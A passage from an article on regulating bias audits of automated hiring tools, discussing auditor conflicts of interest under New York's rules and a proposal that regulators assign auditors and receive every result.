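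Their third proposal is to identify and prevent conflicts of interest. New York requires its auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when data on most applicants' race or sex was missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. That could be because employers don't publish failures. A regulator could find out by assigning the auditors itself and requiring them to send it every result.
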